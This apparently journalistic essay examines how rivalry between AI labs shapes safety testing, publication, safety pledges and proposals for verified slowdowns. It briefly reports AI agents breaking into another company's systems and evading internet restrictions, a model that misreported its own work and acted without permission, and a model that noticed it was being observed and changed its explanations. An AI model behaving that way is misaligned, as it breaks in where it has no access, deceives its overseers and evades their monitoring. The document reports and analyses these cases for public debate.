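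Chinese labs have narrowed the gap with American ones while complying with AI regulation. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public many kinds of chatbot, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. Many of these rules serve censorship, and American legislators have no reason to copy those. But a country can evidently regulate AI and still compete. An American company that cites competition with China as a reason to be exempt from rules has to explain why it can't compete while regulated, since its Chinese rivals have done so.

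## How fear of rivals changes research choices

People who think they are in a race may choose different research and take less care over it. Nobody can run a controlled test of this on AI companies, so for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to play rival technology companies.

### Safe and unsafe steps

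The volunteers played online in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward by one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and also paid slightly more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

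The rules made even a tiny lead very valuable. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60 per cent. Two players who always choose safe will tie, split the prize and earn 59 points each, while two who always choose unsafe will also tie but can expect only about 27 points each. A player who chooses unsafe just once against a rival who never does will finish half a step ahead and can expect about 103 points, while the rival gets fewer than 9.

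Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but both groups chose unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict unsafe play, and it did not. They later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

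They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In their main analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. In one version, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after such a move. But in the model they had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). In that model, the player's own last move was a better predictor, and people who had just played unsafe tended to switch to safe.

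The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe than those who were ahead. This difference was significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe. The finding was also exploratory, so it would need to be confirmed in another experiment before it could guide policy.

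The game's rules alone may have produced some of the effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning could choose the unsafe option for higher pay at no risk. An AI lab in second place, however, can be harmed by its own accidents and by the leader's.

The game also limited the danger to the player's own earnings, whereas a lab that releases a dangerous model may be risking other people's lives. A selfish lab would then have less reason to be careful than the participants had, and a conscientious one would have more, so the results do not show how careful real labs will be. They also do not show that competition makes people less careful, because the study had no comparison group without rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, funded Han's part of the work.

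Many experts believe that competition is dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. Competition among developers and states tied for the most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if nobody took new precautions. These ratings are opinions about the future, and Han is one of the study's many authors, so the ratings add little to the experiment's evidence of how competition affects research.

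### Japan's Fifth Generation

In the 1980s, fear of a foreign rival led two governments to put large sums into AI. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign computer scientists to Tokyo to hear about a new kind of computer. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then much denser chips. The fifth would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge and understand ordinary speech. The project began in 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi, with engineers on loan from Japan's competing electronics companies.

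Japanese firms had already taken much of the world market for televisions and cars, and were doing the same with memory chips. American and British computer companies feared they would be next. The threat was the loss of an industry, although some Americans added that a country without the best computers could not have the best weapons.

The threat's best-known promoters were Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. Their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983) warned that Japan could come to dominate computing and called for an American national effort. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and had helped found companies that sold them. The Japanese had chosen to build machines for much the same kind of AI, so he knew the subject unusually well and also stood to gain if the US government became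 alarmed.

| Programme | Period | Approximate cost | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | Over $400 million | Parallel computers that reason with logic and understand language |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | A driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, a battle planner for the navy |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–1988 | £350 million, of which £200 million came from government | Chips, software engineering, expert systems, easier ways to use computers |

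DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the American programme, and its leaders cited the Japanese project when they asked Congress for money. American computer and chip companies also set up a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, led by a retired admiral, Bobby Ray Inman. In 1984 Congress relaxed competition law to make such ventures easier.

Fear of Japan had its clearest effect on British research. The government had cut its support for AI after a scathing official review in 1973. A British delegation later returned alarmed from the Tokyo conference, and the following year a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom proposed a national programme. The government resumed funding AI largely because Japan was funding it, even though researchers had not answered the review's objections.

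None of the three programmes produced the machines it had promised. The Japanese built working computers with hundreds of processors, but hardly anyone wanted them because ordinary computers were improving so fast. In 1992, the New York Times reported that Japan's government was offering the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. DARPA cut its spending on AI sharply in the late 1980s, although its work on driverless vehicles helped later researchers. Alvey got British universities and companies to work together, but it did not save the industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the firms in the Japanese project, bought most of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

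Japan really was trying to build these machines, so this was not a mistaken race in the strict sense. Its rivals were right to fear Japanese industry, but they feared the wrong project. Fujitsu bought ICL with profits from conventional computers rather than from these machines.

The fear affected how much governments spent more than which methods they chose. American researchers already favoured expert systems before 1981, and the Japanese had taken their programming language, Prolog, from work in France and Britain. Even so, each programme made the others' choice of methods look wiser than it was. All of them gave comparatively little funding to neural networks, the basis of today's AI.

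### Less time for testing

The effect of fear of rivals on the AI labs is harder to determine. Timing alone shows very little, because a lab may change its research soon after a competitor's success for some other reason. The best evidence is a lab's own statement that it acted because of competitors, although the lab may be using them as an excuse. Testimony from staff is also useful.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its new models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had gone through six months of tests before its release in 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers of o3, a newer and more capable model, had only days and complained of too few resources. OpenAI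 had promised to give its models special extra training to check whether anyone could turn them to dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, but it had reportedly done so only with older, weaker models. A former employee also criticised the practice of testing an unfinished version of a model and then releasing a later one.

Johannes Heidecke, who ran OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI argued that automated tests had made the work faster, and that the versions it tested were nearly identical to those it released. A computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took people weeks, and a model that resembles its predecessor may need less study, but automated tests mainly detect dangers that somebody has already thought of, and people need time to discover new ones. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’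 AI push*, one tester called the haste reckless, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do, "and they're all in a rush".

The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. However, one tester quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* blamed growing demand for the technology. A company with eager customers might hurry even if it had no competitors, so the testimony supports fear of rivals as one cause of the shorter tests, but not as the only one. For other labs, timing is often the only evidence. Google, for example, made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, some weeks before it published a safety report, and said the first version was experimental.

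Testing time has not shrunk steadily. In June 2026, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to delay a wider release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The same month, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 for more than two weeks after someone found a way around its safeguards. The government was able to slow both companies even though competition was as strong as ever.

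The government also wanted to avoid slowing AI developers down too much. An order that President Trump signed that June asks developers to let officials examine certain models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) notes that the limit had come down from 90 days and that the arrangement is voluntary. By September Trump was telling AI companies that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. That month ten Chinese companies launched 16 models, and the large American labs launched or updated at least ten. When a new model comes out every few weeks, outsiders have little time to study one before the next arrives, even if each lab tests its own work properly.

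Careful work also takes computing power. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI introduced closer monitoring, with an overhead of about 20 per cent, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A competitor without such monitoring could run more experiments on the same chips. OpenAI accepted the overhead, but only after the accident had embarrassed it.

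### Publishing less

The labs have been more candid about why they publish less. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size and listed its training data. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the size, hardware, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, who had argued in OpenAI's early emails for less openness, told The Verge that competition was at that point the more important reason. This is strong evidence that competition was a cause, because a company that wanted to look responsible would have cited only safety.

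Google also began holding back research. According to the Washington Post, Jeff Dean, its head of AI, told researchers in early 2023 that they could publish papers only after Google had used the work in products. By then Google had seen OpenAI profit from a design that Google had published. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important.

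A Stanford-led group of academics has scored AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the group changed its questions.

A lab may keep research secret to stay ahead of its rivals or to avoid speeding up the whole field. Anthropic has said that it holds back some research on making models more capable for the second reason. Outsiders can't tell which motive is at work just from the absence of a paper, and a lab that has both can mention only the more admirable one.

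Competition can also make companies more open. DeepSeek and Alibaba were behind the American leaders when they published detailed papers and gave away their models, which won them users and attention. If companies are open mainly because they are behind, they may become more secretive as they catch up, since a leader has more secrets worth keeping.

When labs publish less, outside researchers find it harder to check the labs' safety claims, and rivals have to guess how far ahead the others are. In late 2026 OpenAI released figures on how its models had improved at predicting text, hoping labs would adopt a common measure of progress. But the figures come from the company's private code, so nobody else can verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that such figures are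 hard to compare between labs.

### AI that does AI research

A lab that fears falling behind has a strong reason to use AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this is speeding up its work. It warns that the trend could lead to a system that can design its own successor without people. The company does not think this is inevitable, but says it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

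By mid-2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its systems, and the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier, according to Scientific American. METR later assessed Anthropic from outside and found a smaller effect on progress, with the company's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That would still be enough to turn a small lead into a large one if competitors lacked the same help.

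Anthropic's attempt to slow the use of AI models to build their successors shows how competition affects a lab's choices. In November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build the next ones. He recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Amodei said that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

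Suppose that each new model makes research 25 per cent faster than the last, and that a lab produces four models a year. If the lab waits 14 days before using each one, it loses 3.5 days of progress per model, or about two weeks a year. If it waits 90 days, it loses about three months a year. Losing two weeks hardly matters, but three months is a large part of the lead any lab has lately had over its rivals. The shorter wait, however, gives safety researchers little time to study a model before the lab uses it to develop the next one.

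The news report attributes the shorter wait, 14 days instead of 60, to pressure from investors and the race with other labs. This is a reasonable reading, but Amodei did not give that reason in the passages the report quotes. He did cite the race when he explained why Anthropic would not stop altogether. He wrote in the same essay, which *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also describes, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

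Labs would probably automate much of their research even without rivals, because programmers are expensive and an AI that can write a lab's code can also write code for paying customers. Fear of rivals is more useful for explaining why labs continue after warning that this automation could end in a loss of control. In September 2026, senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those who signed a paper that gave such a warning. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, which introduces an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes curbs on using AI to design better AI as the biggest question in the debate about slowing down.

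A lab that automates its research also changes what it researches. It will put more effort into models that write code and run experiments than into models with other strengths, because only the first kind speeds up its research. It may also accept results that its staff do not fully understand, since people who stopped to understand everything would become the slowest part of the process.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

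A lab's safety framework is meant to hold when there is pressure to hurry. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its framework, the Preparedness Framework, for cases where another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, but it must first confirm that the risk has really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

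Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026. In 2023, it had promised to stop developing a model if tests showed that the model had crossed certain risk thresholds and safeguards were not in place. Under the new policy, it will no longer stop if a competitor has already released a similar system, or if Anthropic believes it is not in the lead, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. It still promises safety standards that it calls "industry-leading".

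The main difference is that OpenAI's provision applies only if a rival releases a dangerous system with weaker protection, while Anthropic's pledge can lapse merely because another lab is level with it, even if that lab is being careful. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards above the rival's, which limits how far two labs could lower each other's standards. If OpenAI's safeguards are at 8 on some scale and a rival's are at 4, OpenAI can go down to 5 but not to 3. The similar-sounding term "industry-leading" sets a standard that falls if the whole industry's does.

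Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. The 2024 version said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Over about two and a half years, the exception expanded from covering extreme emergencies to covering the ordinary situation of having a competitor close behind.

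Anthropic said publicly that it made the change because AI had advanced quickly, the American government had done little about safety, and politicians had moved towards "prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth". It also admitted that it might fall behind if it kept too rigidly to its earlier approach, so competition is a documented cause of the change. Anthropic was also under pressure from the Defense Department, which was threatening that same week to cancel its contracts in a dispute over military uses of Claude, but Anthropic did not connect that dispute to the pledge in its explanation.

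The labs have a good argument when the danger is misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company that withholds the same help protects hardly anyone, and it loses customers and influence.

The argument is much weaker for loss of control. Suppose any model without proper safeguards has a 10 per cent chance of escaping its makers' control. If two companies each build one and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is 19 per cent. The second company has nearly doubled the danger, so it cannot use the first company's model to justify its own. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out if OpenAI applies it strictly, but a clause triggered by a rival's position in the race includes no test of overall risk.

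Critics also object that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. A lab that will pause only while it is ahead has promised to be careful when that is easy, and formal models of races suggest that the danger is greatest when competitors are close together. City AM called the change a possible "slippery slope", and reported that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic earlier that year partly over changes to its safety policy. Anthropic can reply that pausing alone would have handed the lead to less careful companies, and that it is more honest to drop a promise than to leave one in place that it would break. The second point is fair, but employees and customers had relied on the promise, and they have reason to ask what the next version of the policy will leave out.

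Rules of this kind resemble a strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han used to model their participants' behaviour. A "Conditionally Safe" player starts with a safe move and then copies the opponent's last move, so two such players stay safe throughout. In their model, this strategy did best when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. But participants could see each other's last move on the screen, whereas a lab has to judge from outside whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable. If it wrongly decides that they are not, it may relax its own and give the competitor a real reason to respond. OpenAI said that it had paused training in 2026 without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards, and that the pause had weakened its competitive position.

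OpenAI has since moved towards stricter rules. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two developments involving the company's own models, the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Pachocki did mention other developers, but as a reason for more safety work, citing the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Fear that others will build something dangerous can make a lab work harder on defences as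 well as on speed.

### When reliability sells

Competition can also reward a lab for being careful, because people do not want to pay for an AI that lies to them or deletes their files. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised the model as both its best-aligned and its most capable. In one of OpenAI's own tests of models operating a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

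Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was more deceptive than the old one about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Anthropic had a stronger model on the market at the time, so the fear of falling behind does not always lead a company to release a model.

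Investors do not necessarily abandon a listed company that announces a delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 10 per cent on the day Amodei announced a 14-day wait and a delay to the company's next model. Share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, so it is not known whether the announcement caused the rise.

Customers reward the kinds of safety they can see. They will notice if an AI ignores their instructions, but they cannot easily tell whether its maker would catch it hiding something. OpenAI reported that in tests of Astra's ability to evade oversight, the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra sometimes detected that it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly. OpenAI also found that the model still struggled to hide its reasoning during complex tasks. A customer comparing the two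 models would see the fall from 18.8 to 3.4 per cent and have little reason to ask whether the newer model's reasoning was harder to monitor.

Very rare disasters create the same difficulty. If a cheaper or faster model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, almost every customer who buys it will be satisfied, and the careful company will have no visible benefit to show for its extra work. Competition therefore reduces everyday unreliability more effectively than it reduces the dangers that made people fear the technology.

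A company that is ahead can more easily put effort into work that customers don't see. After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic use its lead to hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up.

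## Can rivals hold back together?

Even if a country would rather pause when its rival does, it still has to decide whether to believe the rival. With the payoffs used earlier and a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, it should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause too. If the risk is 12 per cent, it needs to be at least 81 per cent sure. Inspections can change a country's estimate that much, but a promise seldom does.

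Suppose a government initially thinks its rival is 35 per cent likely to be holding back. It sends inspectors who would catch a racing rival 70 per cent of the time and would never accuse an honest one. If they find nothing, the government should raise its estimate to about 64 per cent (0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.3)), which is enough for the first case. A second clean inspection raises it to about 86 per cent, enough for both. But the second inspection helps only if it could catch what the first one missed, and inspectors will miss the violation every time if the rival is training its model at a site they don't know about.

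### What a lab would have to show

The evidence a lab has to provide depends on what it has promised. If it has promised to delay a training run, it has to show what its chips are doing. If it has promised not to use a new model to build the next one, it has to open its records of how staff use the model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier lab let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, and called them the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Someone there every day can notice that a supposedly paused team is still busy, which an annual visitor would probably miss.

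Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the labs have not given evaluators the full access promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. In an Associated Press article republished by The Times of Israel, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the audits will remain voluntary and under company control until companies make their commitments firm and public.

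In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, based on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that most such information had previously come from the companies themselves. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace, so it is an encouraging early sign that outsiders can publish things a lab might not welcome. However, METR did the work at Anthropic's invitation.

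The Chinese government has no reason to trust evaluators inside American labs. Rival countries may find it easier to check each other's computing power. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the buildings that house them use as much electricity as a city. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a system, not yet adopted by any country, in which these chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep a log of each training run, and inspectors would check the snapshots from a sample of chips against it. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

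Rules on how labs use their chips could also slow the labs down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring labs to spend minimum shares of their computing power on serving customers and on safety research. If the minimums were 60 and 20 per cent, a lab with 100,000 chips could use at most 20,000 to make its models more capable. Setting the minimum for customers at 100 per cent would amount to a pause. A rule like this is easier to check than a promise to be careful, because customers have their own records of what they bought. But inspectors would still have to decide what counts as safety research, and a lab could disguise research as customer use by setting up a company to act as its customer.

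### What made the INF Treaty work

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched.

Each country had first told the other how many missiles it had and where it kept them. Inspectors then checked the lists and could return at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched its gates around the clock. The factory still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like part of a banned missile, so the inspectors could X-ray what came out. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Both countries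 also used satellites and promised not to interfere with each other's.

Several conditions made this possible. Missiles are large, and the factories that can make them are few and hard to hide. Because the treaty banned a whole class of missile, finding a single new one was proof of a violation. Inspectors also didn't need to learn the most sensitive secrets, since the treaty allowed each side to remove the warheads' nuclear parts and the guidance systems before destroying a missile.

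Perhaps the most important condition was that a little cheating would not have mattered. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had a couple of dozen Soviet-made missiles of a banned type, which were not on the Soviet lists. The disclosure embarrassed Moscow but did not endanger the United States, because both superpowers still had thousands of long-range warheads to retaliate with.

AI meets few of these conditions. Chips and data centres are about as easy to find as missile factories, but they have many permitted uses, and the model is software that somebody can copy in minutes. An agreement to slow down would also be harder to check than a ban. Inspectors who found a lab training a model would have to work out whether it was training too fast. They might need to see the methods that competitors most want to steal, whereas the INF inspectors did not have to examine the warheads.

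AI might also leave much less time to respond to cheating. If a lab has a three-month lead and inspectors come every three months, a rival that starts cheating just after one visit could catch up before the next. Inspections would have to be almost continuous, which is a good argument for stationing evaluators at the labs permanently. The INF Treaty also took six years to negotiate, including a long break after the Soviets walked out, but Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

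The treaty's later history shows that checking has to continue. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and Russia denied it, neither side had inspectors in place who could settle the argument. The treaty collapsed in 2019. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that an AI slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, and the comparison supports that view on most of these points.

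### Calls and pauses in 2026

Labs and their employees made several attempts at restraint in the second half of 2026. Only some of them required anybody to slow down.

| Date | Step | Did it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' letter | Yes, it was a request to the US government |
| August | OpenAI slows training | No |
| 6 September | Pachocki's essay | Yes, it proposed that labs coordinate if safety work falls behind |
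| 12 September | Amodei's essay | The evaluators did not; limits on the industry's pace did |
| 12–13 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorse Amodei's plan | Altman promised evaluators; Musk and Hassabis promised no slowdown of their own |
| September | OpenAI pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
| November | Anthropic delays its next training run | No |

In total, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group. The letter stated that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Signing gave no advantage to rivals because it didn't commit any company to anything.

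The letter provided some assurance. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Hunters in a stag hunt benefit from knowing that the others would also prefer the stag. But the signatories were mostly researchers, and some of the people who decide how fast to go had not signed.

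Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But a few weeks later, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI unilaterally paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Business Standard reports that early evidence about the hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra model was another reason. OpenAI never said how much the pause had cost. Astra was still one of the two or three strongest models available when it was released on 3 September, so no rival seems to have gained much. Anthropic, which had found break-ins by its own models, also said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

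On 6 September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted the industry to make its safety work keep pace with AI's progress or coordinate to slow down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) points out that OpenAI announced the same day that it had built an automated research intern. Two days later, the company revealed that a model stronger than Astra had produced a proof for one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Pachocki was sincere enough to include his own company in his public warning, but his essay did not slow it down.

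Amodei's essay of 12 September went further by promising that Anthropic would admit evaluators whatever its competitors did. The rest of his plan depended on other labs and governments. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right and repeated an earlier suggestion that labs review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the plan to his own proposal for a standards body, which would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. These endorsements required little of the three men. Altman's was the most useful because he matched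 a specific commitment, though admitting evaluators does not by itself slow a lab down.

Altman accepted that safety work would slow AI down, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Later that month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figures.

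Shelving the release probably delayed OpenAI by two months at most, since Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that a newer version, Astra 6.2, was out by late November. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, and may have won customers while OpenAI had nothing new to sell. But Anthropic had been working on these models anyway, and the gap between releases was too short for anyone to measure the effect.

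OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public, and Altman said safety was the reason. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a rival getting something that the more cautious company did without. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait. According to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, OpenAI was on course to spend $45 billion more than it took in that year, a shortfall about 80 per cent larger than earlier forecasts.

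### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. No accident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it was giving up as much as half of its lead.

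UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that during the delay Anthropic continued smaller experiments, which would make up for some of the lost time. The company had also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. If those transfers last, they may matter more than the six-week delay, because a training run can restart in January while the engineers who would have improved it are still working on safety and security.

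Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blogger also found the delay listed among the risks to investors in the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its share sale on 26 October. This makes the delay more believable, because a company can be sued for lying in a prospectus. It also means that the decision was at least a month old when Amodei announced it.

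Anthropic may not have lost much money. Világgazdaság reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27 per cent of it on serving paying customers. Much of the rest went on training and research, so going more slowly could improve its profits. Its shares had risen 15.9 per cent by the close of trading on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay, partly because funds had to buy the stock as it joined an index. In September, by contrast, AI shares had fallen after several labs called for a slowdown at once.

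Anthropic probably sacrificed more by holding back Mythos earlier in the year than it did with the six-week delay. In October Amodei wrote that the company had kept the model from general release between February and June, and had likely given up much of a several-month lead. He received much less attention for this than for the delay.

It is too early to know whether rivals gained from Anthropic's latest delay. In a statement published the same day, OpenAI proposed that labs stop at agreed levels of capability until they can show that their safeguards are adequate, but it did not announce a delay of its own.

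### Refusal and suspicion

The Trump administration rejected slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. President Trump said later that month that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Bessent's argument is sound if China is certain to race and its victory would be as bad as he thinks. But he stated as fact that China would refuse to pause before anyone had offered it a deal. The usual way to find out whether a rival would refuse is through an agreement that lets each side check the other.

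Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had a different objection. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back without an agreement. It is less helpful if the danger comes from the labs' combined pace, because each lab can delay a faulty product without slowing progress at the frontier.

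Other critics suspect that the leaders want to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's request that the US government exempt the labs from some antitrust law. That law normally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because cartels do this to raise prices. Gomez said that a small group of companies from one country should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a law on frontier AI, noted that technology companies have often called for rules in public while paying lobbyists to oppose them.

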